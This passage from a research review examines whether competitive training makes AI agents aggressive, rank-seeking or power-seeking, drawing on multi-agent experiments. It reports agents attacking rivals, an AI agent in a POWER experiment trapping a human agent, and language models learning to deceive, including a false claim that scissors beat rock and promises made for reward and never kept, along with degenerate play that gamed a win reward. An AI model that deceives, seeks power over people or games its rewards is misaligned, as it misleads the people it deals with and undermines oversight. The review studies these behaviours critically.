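Training comes closer to selection in a group when each agent has its own network. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples. AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, trained against several pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies. In "Malthusian" reinforcement learning, groups of agents grow or shrink according to how much reward they earn, and crowding then pushes agents away from strategies that many others use.

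How well an agent does can then depend on which other agents are present. In Ananda Kumar's experiments, agents that had trained partly against fixed outside opponents were the hardest for every outsider to beat. Yet in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average. Among the top 20 agents in a larger tournament, 15% of possible trios formed a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which each agent beat one of the others and lost to the other.

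Two-player games leave no room for coalitions or an audience, both of which are important in accounts of human status. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that arms races in two-player zero-sum games eventually run out of new strategies. As players improve, the good strategies narrow to a small set that beat one another in a cycle.

### Evolving an agent's rewards

Population-based training is the closest counterpart to selection in a group, and it can also change the rewards that agents learn from. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes 30 agents trained this way to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players could also "tag" opponents, which sent those opponents back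 to their base and made them drop any flag they were carrying.

Each player took 4,500 actions in a five-minute game. Agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, so the researchers gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having the other team score. They decided which rewards would be positive and which negative, but the size of each reward started out random.

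Each agent learned by reinforcement learning from its own internal rewards. At intervals, the training program compared pairs of agents using ratings based on their wins and losses. It gave the lower-rated agent a copy of the higher-rated agent's network, internal rewards and training settings, and sometimes raised or lowered the copied rewards by 20%. Rewards that helped agents win could therefore spread, much as rewards for aggression did in the simulated animals.

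Early in training, the agents had a large internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag. That reward later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other team score both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end of training. Quake's standard points include no penalty when the other team scores.

The evolved rewards also made the agents better players. The researchers tested otherwise similar agents in a version of the game without opponents. Agents trained with Quake's standard points scored 14 flags per match, and those trained with evolved rewards scored 23. Agents that had both evolved rewards and a more elaborate memory system won more often than strong human players in the full game.

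Selection for winning had thus strengthened a reward for acting against opponents. Google DeepMind (2019), whose researchers ran the project, says the internal rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals", which is a stronger claim than the results support. The rewards determined how training adjusted each network, but a trained agent might value tagging for its own sake or use it only to help its team win. As with the delivery robots, the test would be whether the agent still found ways to tag opponents once it knew that tagging did not help its team win.

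Even if the agents valued tagging for its own sake, this would not be a desire for status. None of the 13 events involved rank or making others give way, so selection could not produce a reward for either.

Unlike in animal evolution, a copied agent also inherited everything the better agent had learned, whereas a lamb has to learn for itself whom to fight. Teammates came from the same population, so an agent might play alongside one that could later replace it. But undermining a teammate would not have helped much, because both would have shared the loss.

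### Ranking agents against each other

Population-based training compares agents by a score, and the choice of score can reward agents for harming others. Suppose agents A, B and C all play each other. In its match against B, A can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of B's.

| | Total if A does not attack | Total if A attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 19 |
| B | 22 | 17 |
| C | 18 | 18 |

If each agent's reward is its own point total, attacking lowers A's reward by one point. If only first place is rewarded, A benefits from the attack because it moves from second place to first. C also moves up a place without doing anything.

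The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld discusses this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. The simplest solution is to reward agents in proportion to their own points, but many tournaments mainly reward a high rank. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups, with each agent playing only against the other group and ranked only within its own. If A and C were in one group and B in the other, A would lose a point relative to C by attacking B.

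The split removes the reward for lowering an opponent's score, but an agent could still benefit from taking points from an opponent. The split also halves the number of opponents each agent faces, which makes the results less reliable. If outsiders combine the two groups into a single ranking that people care about, agents again have an incentive to lower their opponents' scores.

As with selection in animal groups, the incentive to harm opponents is usually strongest when there are few competitors. However, if a large tournament has only two serious contenders, they would also benefit from harming each other if they could recognise each other. Oesterheld suspects that this problem is small in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much oneself, but larger in more complex games.

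The choice of score affects which agent ranks first, even without harmful acts. In a tournament of 50 card-playing agents, Ananda Kumar found that the agent with the most wins overall ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. Selecting for total wins would favour agents that beat weak opponents by large margins, while selecting for opponents beaten would favour agents that narrowly beat many opponents.

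A learning algorithm could also introduce relative scoring by accident, because some algorithms judge a result by how far it is above or below a group average. This doesn't reward harm if the agent is scored only on its own points and the average covers only its own results. But if the average included the opponent's score from the same match, A's attack would lower its own score by 1 and the average of the two scores by 3. A's result would then look 2 points better, and training would reinforce the attack.

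| In an animal group | In self-play with one network | In population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate individuals compete | Copies of one network compete | Agents with separate networks compete |
| Payoffs depend on what rivals do | The same | The same |
| Successful traits spread through offspring | Successful actions become more likely | Successful actions become more likely, and better agents leave copies |
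| Losers may die or leave no young | No counterpart | Copies of better agents replace worse ones |
| Mutation creates new variants | Exploration produces new behaviour | Exploration and random changes to settings do so |
| Offspring inherit genes but must learn skills | The network keeps what it has learned | Copies inherit learned skills |
| Selection can change what feels rewarding | No counterpart, because designers fix the reward | Possible, as in capture the flag, within limits that designers set |
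| Success is measured over a whole life | Credit goes to single moves or whole games | Learning credits moves or games, and copying depends on results over many games |
| Harming a rival can raise relative payoff | Only if the reward is relative, as in zero-sum games | Possible if the program ranks agents against their opponents |
| Allies and bystanders affect rank | No counterpart in two-player games | Depends on the game |

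## Dominance and coalitions among small trained agents

Most simulated animals in earlier models formed hierarchies by following rules their modellers had written, such as fleeing after a defeat. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ram Rachum and colleagues left such rules out. They gave groups of six agents a standard learning algorithm and a simple game with no separate reward for rank, and the agents still formed pecking orders.

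### Six agents playing Chicken

The game is a version of hawk-dove that game theorists call Chicken. Every round splits the six agents into random pairs, and each agent chooses hawk or dove knowing only which opponent it faces. The rewards are:

| Reward to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −10 | 5 |
| a dove | −2 | 0 |

Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations separately so that each could develop its own dominance order. They counted one agent as dominant over another if, when the two met, its rate of playing hawk was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's.

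The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained a cycle. Six agents form 15 pairs, which allow 32,768 possible hierarchies, and 720 of these are linear, meaning they contain no cycle. If a coin toss had settled each pair, only about 2% of populations would have had a linear hierarchy.

An agent's place in the order seems to have been a matter of luck. No agent was stronger than another, and all used the same algorithm. If 283 populations each picked one of the 720 linear orders at random, they would produce about 234 different ones on average, and the experiment produced 231. (This assumes that 17 populations had cycles, one for each cyclic hierarchy.)

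Rachum and colleagues also compared groups of 12 agents with groups of 12 male mice. In both, cycles were least likely at the top and bottom of the order. This similarity is weak evidence that mice and agents form ranks in the same way, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice, and because middle ranks can take part in more of the possible cycles.

### Rank as a way to coordinate

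Suppose the agents cannot tell their opponents apart and all play hawk with the same probability $p$. Playing hawk then earns $-10p+5(1-p)$ on average, and playing dove earns $-2p$. The two are equal when $p=5/13$, or about 38%. Each agent then averages −0.77, less than the 0 each would get if both played dove.

If one member of a pair always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets −2, an average of 1.5. Neither can gain by changing alone, since the dominant agent would drop from 5 to 0 and the subordinate from −2 to −10. In a linear order of six, the average rewards from top to bottom are 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2. Only the lowest agent does worse than it would if the agents could not recognise one another.

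Agents that cannot recognise each other could still settle into fixed types. If two of the six always play hawk and the other four always play dove, no agent gains by switching. The hawks average 2 and the doves −0.8, but the group averages only 0.13 per agent because the two hawks sometimes meet each other and pairs of doves get nothing.

Rachum and colleagues tested how much recognition mattered by sometimes replacing the opponent's identity with a random one. They trained ten populations at each of 11 replacement rates, from 0% to 100%. The more reliably agents could identify their opponents, the more the members of a pair differed in aggression, and so the clearer the ranks.

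Rank in this game therefore works much like ownership in the "Bourgeois" strategy, where the owner fights and the intruder retreats. Both agents can predict from their ranks who will yield. An agent has reason to follow the order even if it cares only about its own reward and not about outranking others.

### What the agents learned

By the end of training, each agent had learned a response to each of its five opponents. The third-ranked agent in a linear order plays hawk against the three ranked below it and dove against the two ranked above it. In every settled pair, one agent had learned to threaten and the other to yield, so training produced as much submission as aggression.

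What the agents learned about one opponent also seems to have affected how they treated others. In another experiment, Rachum and colleagues grouped a few experienced agents with untrained newcomers, which took the identities of the agents they replaced. An experienced agent treated each newcomer as it had treated that newcomer's predecessor. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched the old hierarchy, compared with 50% by chance.

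The experienced agents take no part in games between two newcomers, so the newcomers must have carried over what they learned elsewhere. A newcomer that keeps beating an experienced agent may become more aggressive towards everyone, which would resemble the winner effect in animals. Arithmetic suggests that this could explain most of the result. For any two newcomers, there is an even chance that at least one experienced agent ranks between them, yielding to one and threatening the other. If these pairs always reproduce the old order and the remaining pairs do so half the time, the match would average 75%.

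Such carry-over would also explain why nearly all the hierarchies were linear. Each agent uses one network against all opponents, so an update that makes it bolder against one can make it bolder against others. If agents learned about each opponent separately, there would be no reason to expect agent A to dominate C just because A dominates B and B dominates C.

The experiment does not show whether any agent seeks rank. The agents could only choose hawk or dove, and they saw only the opponent's identity, so they could not have noticed if rank had stopped bringing rewards. A better test would give agents new ways to gain rank, such as giving up some reward to face weaker opponents, and let them observe that rank no longer brought rewards. If they still gave up reward to gain rank, that would suggest a drive.

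Rachum and colleagues propose an extension that comes closer to status-seeking, using learning algorithms that account for how an agent's behaviour changes what its opponents learn. An agent with such an algorithm might act tough now so that others learn to yield later. This would be a strategy for gaining rank, although the agent could still value rank only as a means to reward.

### Roles without a prize

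Agents can settle into dominant and submissive roles even when they have no prize to fight over. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid without colliding. Each got a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Although the agents started in symmetrical positions, one learned to go straight while the other learned to step aside or wait. The agent that first discovered the reward became the one that went straight.

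Collision avoidance is enough to produce this result, because an agent does best by going straight if the other gives way and by giving way if the other goes straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not report how many training runs ended this way, so their experiment is better evidence that such roles can form than of how often they do.

Other researchers use "hierarchy" more broadly. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) measures it among agents that share a goal by calculating how strongly each agent's actions depend on the states of the others. An agent's net influence is its influence on the others minus their influence on it, and in any pair, the agent with more net influence counts as the leader. An agent can therefore be a leader even if no agent threatens another or gives anything up.

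Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, simulated agents that inherit their abilities but do not learn. More able agents were more likely to lead when groups gathered food and got a larger share of it. Stable hierarchies formed reliably only when mutations kept creating large differences in ability. The agents playing Chicken did not need such differences. Because Mao and Tino wrote the advantages of high standing into the rules, their model shows how a ranking can persist but does not show how agents come to compete for one.

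### Aggression when food is scarce

In these games, a hawk gets its reward as soon as the dove yields. Older experiments tested whether agents would learn to attack when attacking brought no immediate reward. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed two agents in a game called Gathering, where each apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The attacker gets no points for this, so the only possible benefit is having the apples to itself.

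The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit kept a rival out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly left each other alone.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. If one apple appears every four steps and two agents share the apples equally, an agent that removes its rival for 25 steps gains about three apples. Spending five steps taking aim loses it less than one. If apples are so plentiful that each agent can pick one at every step, removing the rival gains nothing and taking aim loses five apples.

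Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful policies, trained where apples were plentiful, against aggressive ones trained where they were scarce. Most of the settings that posed a dilemma posed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both would do better if both were peaceful. Two aggressive agents take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets.

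Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, probably because the extra apples come only after the attack. Larger neural networks also led to more aggression in this game, but they led to more hunting together in the researchers' other game, Wolfpack, where two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby at the capture. The results therefore don't show that more capable agents are generally more hostile. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the extra capacity helped agents learn the more difficult of the rewarding behaviours.

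The agents in Gathering learned to remove rivals as a step towards getting apples, but this does not mean that they wanted to remove them. Leibo and colleagues interpret the behaviour as arising "by habit", because researchers also use their type of algorithm to explain habit learning in animals. They moved policies trained under scarcity into games with more apples to compare rewards, rather than to test whether the agents kept firing. Even if the agents had kept firing, this could have been a habit rather than a drive.

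A demonstration from the same year produced similar behavior with many more agents. In the gathering game of *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training large populations, agents learned to rush for food first and to try to kill any rival that came close. Unlike Leibo and colleagues' experiments, the demonstration did not compare different levels of scarcity.

Researchers still use Gathering as a test. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' policies, and the agents can still either share the apples or attack to monopolise them. Scarcity can cause trouble even when agents cannot attack. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied populations of agents that each decided whether to try to use a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or the number of other agents. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement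 learning and a mix of different AI models both made overload more likely. The agents reduced this risk when they formed "tribes".

### Learning to form alliances

In capture the flag, the designers choose the teams, so the agents never decide whom to side with. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies whether agents can learn to form alliances themselves.

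Alliances are difficult because each partner may be tempted to betray the other or may fear betrayal. Hughes and colleagues randomly generated 1,000 simple three-player games. In 54% of them, one player could follow a fixed policy that left the other two in this dilemma.

In a three-player game called Matching, for example, a player that makes a different choice from both others gets nothing, and the other two split the reward. If one player always makes the same choice, the other two do best by switching together, which earns each of them half the reward, but either one gets nothing if it switches alone. In simulations, the two learning players almost always ended up copying the player that never switched, so each of the three got a third of the reward.

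The researchers also trained agents on a longer game, Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player either gives one of its starting chips to another player or throws it away. When the starting chips run out, the player who has received the most wins, and players who tie for first place share the reward. If everyone throws their chips away, each player gets a third. Two players who exchange chips can get half each and leave the third with nothing. But a player does better if it accepts a partner's chip and gives nothing back.

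Independent learners soon stopped giving chips and ended up in a three-way draw. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied a learner's gifts, that learner began to give, and the two shared the win. So the agents could learn to exchange chips with a reliable partner, but could not become one by learning together. Random seating in each game also made it hard for them to treat a partner according to its record in earlier games.

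Hughes and colleagues then let agents make contracts. On each turn, an agent could name a partner and propose what each of them would do. If the two agents' proposals matched, they became a binding contract. Two agents with this ability consistently beat a third that lacked it. When all three had it, they competed to sign contracts, and those that signed more tended to collect more chips.

In another version, agents could break a contract but lost a point if they failed to carry it out within six steps. This was harder to learn, because agents that still acted at random often broke their contracts and learned not to sign any. The researchers therefore made agents sometimes propose matching contracts during training. The agents first agreed to throw chips away and only later learned that agreeing to exchange them was useful. Two-player alliances eventually formed here too, though the agents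 exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts.

These results differ from those of Gavrilets and colleagues' alliance model, where fighting on the same side automatically makes two individuals more likely to help each other again. Agents that learn only from reward have no such loyalty unless it earns them more reward. The contracts made loyalty rewarding, but agents that sign a contract to win more chips need not value allies for their own sake.

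Giving agents a concern for their allies can leave them worse off. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes agents with built-in preferences about the agents they were connected to. In two games with shared resources, agents bound to a clique gathered less than those outside it, who were free to act selfishly and exploited them. A concern for allies can therefore survive selection based on individual rewards only if the agents who have it are somehow protected from outsiders. Many agents also went through a phase during training when they fired at others much more often.

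### Do unrelated goals lead to conflict?

The agents described so far pursued the same apples, chips or right of way. Agents with unrelated goals might still compete if both need the same resources or freedom of movement. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) examined this using POWER, an estimate of how useful a situation is for achieving many different goals.

To calculate it, they gave an agent a large number of randomly chosen reward functions, each representing a possible goal. An agent's POWER in a situation is the average future reward it can expect from there across all those goals:

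$\mathrm{POWER}(s)=\dfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[V(s)-R(s)]$

Here $V(s)$ is the total reward from situation $s$ on, with later rewards counting for less, and $R(s)$ is the reward in $s$. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step. A junction in a maze usually has more POWER than a dead end because an agent can reach more places from it.

The experiments involved two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI. The human agent learned the best policy for each of its goals as if it were alone. The researchers then froze those policies and found the AI agent's best response to each. This represents an AI that learns too quickly for the human to adapt to it.

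In a maze with 31 cells, situations with more POWER for one agent tended to have less for the other, although their goals were statistically unrelated. The correlations between their POWER across all situations were:

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

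When the agents could not share a cell, short-sighted agents both had less POWER next to each other, so they had a common interest in staying apart. For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. Signs of this appeared quite suddenly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

In an earlier experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation was about −0.5 when the agents' goals were unrelated. It reached zero only when the goals themselves had a correlation of about 0.2. The agents therefore needed some overlap in their goals to avoid conflict.

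However, some of this conflict comes from the design. Each agent had a separate random reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so its reward depended on where the other one stood even when they could pass through each other. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, there would have been no correlation in the mazes where they could share a cell. Two delivery robots with different parcels would be closer to that case, unless they got in each other's way.

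The corridor result depends less on this feature, because blocking a corridor restricts the other agent's movements whatever its goal is. But POWER measures only how useful a position would be, and nothing in the experiment gave either agent the goal of gaining POWER for its own sake.

### Limiting power in a team

Power over others can also become concentrated in a team whose members share a goal. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another as how much it could reduce the other's future reward by changing its own action for a single step. This definition measures the ability to do harm, whereas POWER measures the ability to achieve many goals.

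Researchers trained agents to maximise their task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others had over them. In a simple example, one action earns 3 but lets the other player reduce that to 0, while a safer action always earns 2. The penalty makes the risky action worth $3-3\lambda$, so the agent should choose the safer one when $\lambda$ is above a third.

Li and Dennis tested this in a kitchen game with two cooks, one with access to onions and the other to tomatoes. Each has a private pot, and they share a closer one. The team makes nine soups if one cook uses the shared pot and eight if both use their own. But the other cook can ruin a soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that loses 100,000 points.

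The main method subtracted the penalty at every step. On average over five training runs, it gave these results:

| | Reward from the task | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no penalty | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Kitchen, with penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Explosion, no penalty | 104.7 | 139,950 and 242,364 |
| Explosion, with penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The cooks gave up about 10% of their reward and became much less vulnerable to each other. A simpler method, which sometimes replaced a teammate's action with sabotage during training, worked in the ordinary kitchen but failed to remove the danger of an explosion. Sabotage happened in only about one step in 10,000 ($\lambda = 0.0001$), too rarely for the agents to learn from it reliably.

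Both cooks in the untreated kitchen received the same reward, so neither had a reason to want power over the other. One still gained the ability to do great damage, because the most productive arrangement allowed it. Designers who look only for power-seeking motives could miss this kind of risk.

Li and Dennis did not test the penalty among rivals, where it might work less well. It discourages an agent from being vulnerable, but not from having power over others. In Gathering, a rival can do no harm while it is out of the game, so the penalty could make agents more likely to attack first.

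## Language models trained or tested in competition

The small agents in those games began with random behaviour and no information about people. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, which is full of rivalry, flattery, threats and office politics. If such a model starts giving orders to other models, it may be imitating people or following its prompt, the text that describes its situation and contains its instructions. The behaviour may also come from training that rewarded winning.

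To test whether competition could produce a drive for power, the most useful experiments compare the same model, with the same prompt, before and after competitive training. Only the effect of training bears directly on this question, since a model that acts like a boss because its prompt calls it one is following an instruction.

### Rank and conflict without competitive training

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapted a 1972 experiment in which pairs of Air Force men judged whether a pattern was mostly black or mostly white. Each man saw his partner's answer and could then change his own. Men who believed their partner outranked them deferred more often, although rank was irrelevant to the task.

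In Barkett's version, two language models read the same film review and rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each model then learned about its partner, saw both ratings and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. The models were GPT-4.1-nano and the older, weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, with about 500 trials for each arrangement:

| Pair | Roles in the prompt | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
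|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | first senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | none | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | first senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-3.5-turbo | first junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

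Calling GPT-4.1-nano the senior expert cut its deference to GPT-3.5-turbo from 76% to 37%. GPT-3.5-turbo's behaviour hardly changed with its own role. In a pilot that described only the partners' qualifications and experience, the gap in deference was 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The large gaps appeared once the prompt named a team leader and stated whose judgement should carry more weight. These results support Barkett's conclusion that the models were responding to instructions more than to social signals.

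Barkett also concludes that differences in ability matter more than assigned rank, because GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to GPT-4.1-nano far more than one copy of GPT-4.1-nano deferred to another. But the stronger model deferred to the weaker one just as often when their roles were equal. With no roles, the only information either model had about its partner was a single rating. A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model often give the same rating, so neither can move towards the other's. Two different models would disagree more often and so have more chances to defer.

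The experiment measured how models behave in an assigned rank. The models could not gain or lose the senior role, so the experiment could not test whether they wanted it.

In an earlier study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had models play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. The highest scorers survived into the next generation, and newcomers received the survivors' strategies as advice in their prompts. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o did not. The survival rule was the same for both models, so the difference must have come from what they had learned beforehand.

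*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more society-like grid world where agents, each run by a language model, eat, age and die. They can send messages, have offspring, leave written notes for others to find, and take energy from a neighbour. The designers set no overall objective but told each agent how much energy and time it had left.

In one exchange, an agent repeatedly took energy from a neighbour. The neighbour took some back "in self-defense" and warned of countermeasures, and the first agent moved away to avoid conflict. Late in one run, notes appeared with orders for every agent to report to a "command hub" or face "decisive action". Declarations of independence appeared in reply, followed by a new note threatening destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

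Orders backed by threats are attempts at dominance, and the declarations resemble foragers' resistance to a would-be chief. But the networks behind these agents never changed during the simulation, so successful bullying could not have trained a drive into them. Their training data included human writing about mandates and manifestos, and the designers had included stealing among the possible actions. Selection could still act on the agents' personality traits, which offspring inherit with small changes. If domineering agents left more offspring, domineering descriptions would become more common in the prompts, even though the underlying model stayed the same.

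### Self-play as practice for reasoning

Researchers now use competitive self-play to train language models, mainly to improve their reasoning. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually requires a large supply of problems with known answers. Games don't need these answers because their rules determine the score, and self-play provides opponents of the right strength.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. The models played against themselves and were rewarded only for the final result. The training method compared each result with the average for that role, because moving first in tic-tac-toe gives an advantage unrelated to skill. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning.

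The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the games contained no such questions. A version with eight billion parameters improved from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models that had more prior training gained less; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, rose from 23.9% to 25.9%.

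Competition accounted for only part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model, which raised its average to 39.7% and produced more than half of the gain from self-play. Training against a fixed opponent also helped less than self-play. The model's win rate against one such opponent rose from zero to 62.5%, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

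Some ways of thinking carried over from the games to mathematics. Late in training, the model worked through cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. Training to win can therefore change how a model behaves when it has no opponent. A habit of treating others as opponents might spread in the same way.

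Liu and colleagues' main results do not address that possibility, because they cover reasoning tests and other games. Their closest test of deception is a game called Truth and Deception, which was not part of the training. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 49.6% of games and the model trained on all three games won 84.0%. But a model trained only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no deceit, won 79.9%, and the standard instruction-following version of the model won 75.5% without this self-play. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from getting better at text games in general. Winning at deception when the rules call for it is also different from being dishonest elsewhere.

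In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on two competitive games, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and a cooperative one, a small version of Hanabi. In Hanabi, a card game, players give each other hints and share a reward for every card they play correctly. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe also got better at Hanabi, so rewarding it for beating opponents did not stop it from cooperating when cooperation was rewarded. However, Hanabi has no opponents, so a desire to come out on top could not have been observed there.

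Yuan and colleagues then tested their models in systems where several copies work on a problem. Training on all three games raised the average score from 72.5% to 76.0% in a system where the copies debate each other, and from 79.1% to 82.2% in one where they collaborate. The researchers argue that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games prepare them for collaboration. The evidence is thin, because the model trained only on poker and the one trained only on Hanabi scored the same in the collaborative system.

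The paper also reports an 11.5% reduction in "inter-agent misalignment", which refers to failures of teamwork, such as ignoring a partner's input or straying from the task, rather than to power-seeking. This is mild evidence that self-play on a mixture of games doesn't make a model worse at teamwork.

### Bargaining and lying in conversation

Board games leave little room for promises, lies or alliances. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied self-play to conversation, with a single model speaking for every participant.

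The first setting was a collection of social situations in which two characters usually want incompatible things. One might want to sell apples at $2.00 a pound to a shopkeeper who wants to pay $1.50. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored both participants on seven criteria, including whether they achieved their goal, kept their secrets and maintained the relationship. Each participant's reward was its total score.

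In 100 conversations with the untrained version, the trained model did better on most measures. It improved especially in seeking compromise, which was not one of the seven criteria. Jiang and colleagues conclude that collaboration can emerge even under competition. However, only the characters' goals conflicted. Both participants could score well on their relationship, and both could get partial credit for meeting halfway, so compromise was a good way to earn reward.

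One of their examples shows a weakness of such training. A character who wants fried chicken gets it by promising a visit to a salad bar the next day. The conversation ends before then, so the model can earn credit for making the promise without having to keep it.

The second setting was Werewolf, a much more openly hostile party game. A few players are secretly werewolves and know each other's roles. Everyone else is a villager, and after each round the players vote to eliminate someone. The werewolves win if they equal or outnumber the villagers. Winners got a reward of 1, or less if the group had eliminated them early, and losers got nothing. Unlike the two-player games, Werewolf has both coalitions and an audience.

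Training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves who survived to the end hid their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those the group eliminated. The survivors also manipulated votes more often (43% against 26%) and supported fellow werewolves more often (41% against 32%). Deception was associated with survival, which is how the game is meant to work. Because these figures don't compare the trained model with the untrained one, they don't show how much training increased the model's deception.

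The model may have learned to lie before it began competing. Before self-play, Jiang and colleagues trained it to imitate games by human experts, who presumably lied well. Self-play could then have made some of those tactics more common.

Rewarding victory also selects for models that play better than their rivals, even if all of them play badly. One side always wins in Werewolf, so models that repeated the game's instructions or switched between languages could still collect the reward, and training easily broke down as a result. The researchers had to use GPT-5 to withhold credit from poor turns.

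### What training does to cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that competitive training can change a model's social behaviour. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, they trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two similar games. Each agent's reward was its own score, so the games were not zero-sum.

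In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each per round, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers called the choices A and B and left out the game's name so that models could not just recall what they had read about it. At first, all the models earned more than the 1 point per round that two constant defectors would each get, but their scores fell towards that level as training went on.

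Another game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors card, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning card and 1 to the other. After exchanging messages, both players say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the coins are divided in proportion to their demands.

If the player with the winning card takes all ten coins, that player gets 100 points and the other gets 0, so each would average 50 over many rounds. If both always demand all ten, they get five each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning card and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. So by demanding everything, the player with the losing card gains 5 points and deprives the other of 50.

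Ordinary multi-agent training led to this outcome. The agents told each other honestly which cards they held but still demanded all the coins.

The models had the same prompts at the start of training as at the end, so neither the prompts nor human writing can explain why the models became greedy. When Piche and colleagues rewarded agents for the two players' combined score, the same kind of training on the same game produced agents that averaged 49.9, almost the maximum. The greed therefore came from rewarding each agent for its own score, not from training agents together.

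Agents learned to deceive their opponents when doing so could win them more coins. The researchers trained one agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they had set to reason only briefly. The agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. An agent trained against GPT-5 nano learned a similar trick, though the researchers ran that experiment only once. In self-play, agents had little to gain by lying about their cards because the opponent demanded everything regardless.

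To prevent greed, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to $A_t$, which measures how much better than average the agent's own results were from round $t$ onwards. The new method reinforces it according to

$A_t+\beta\gamma B_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k$,

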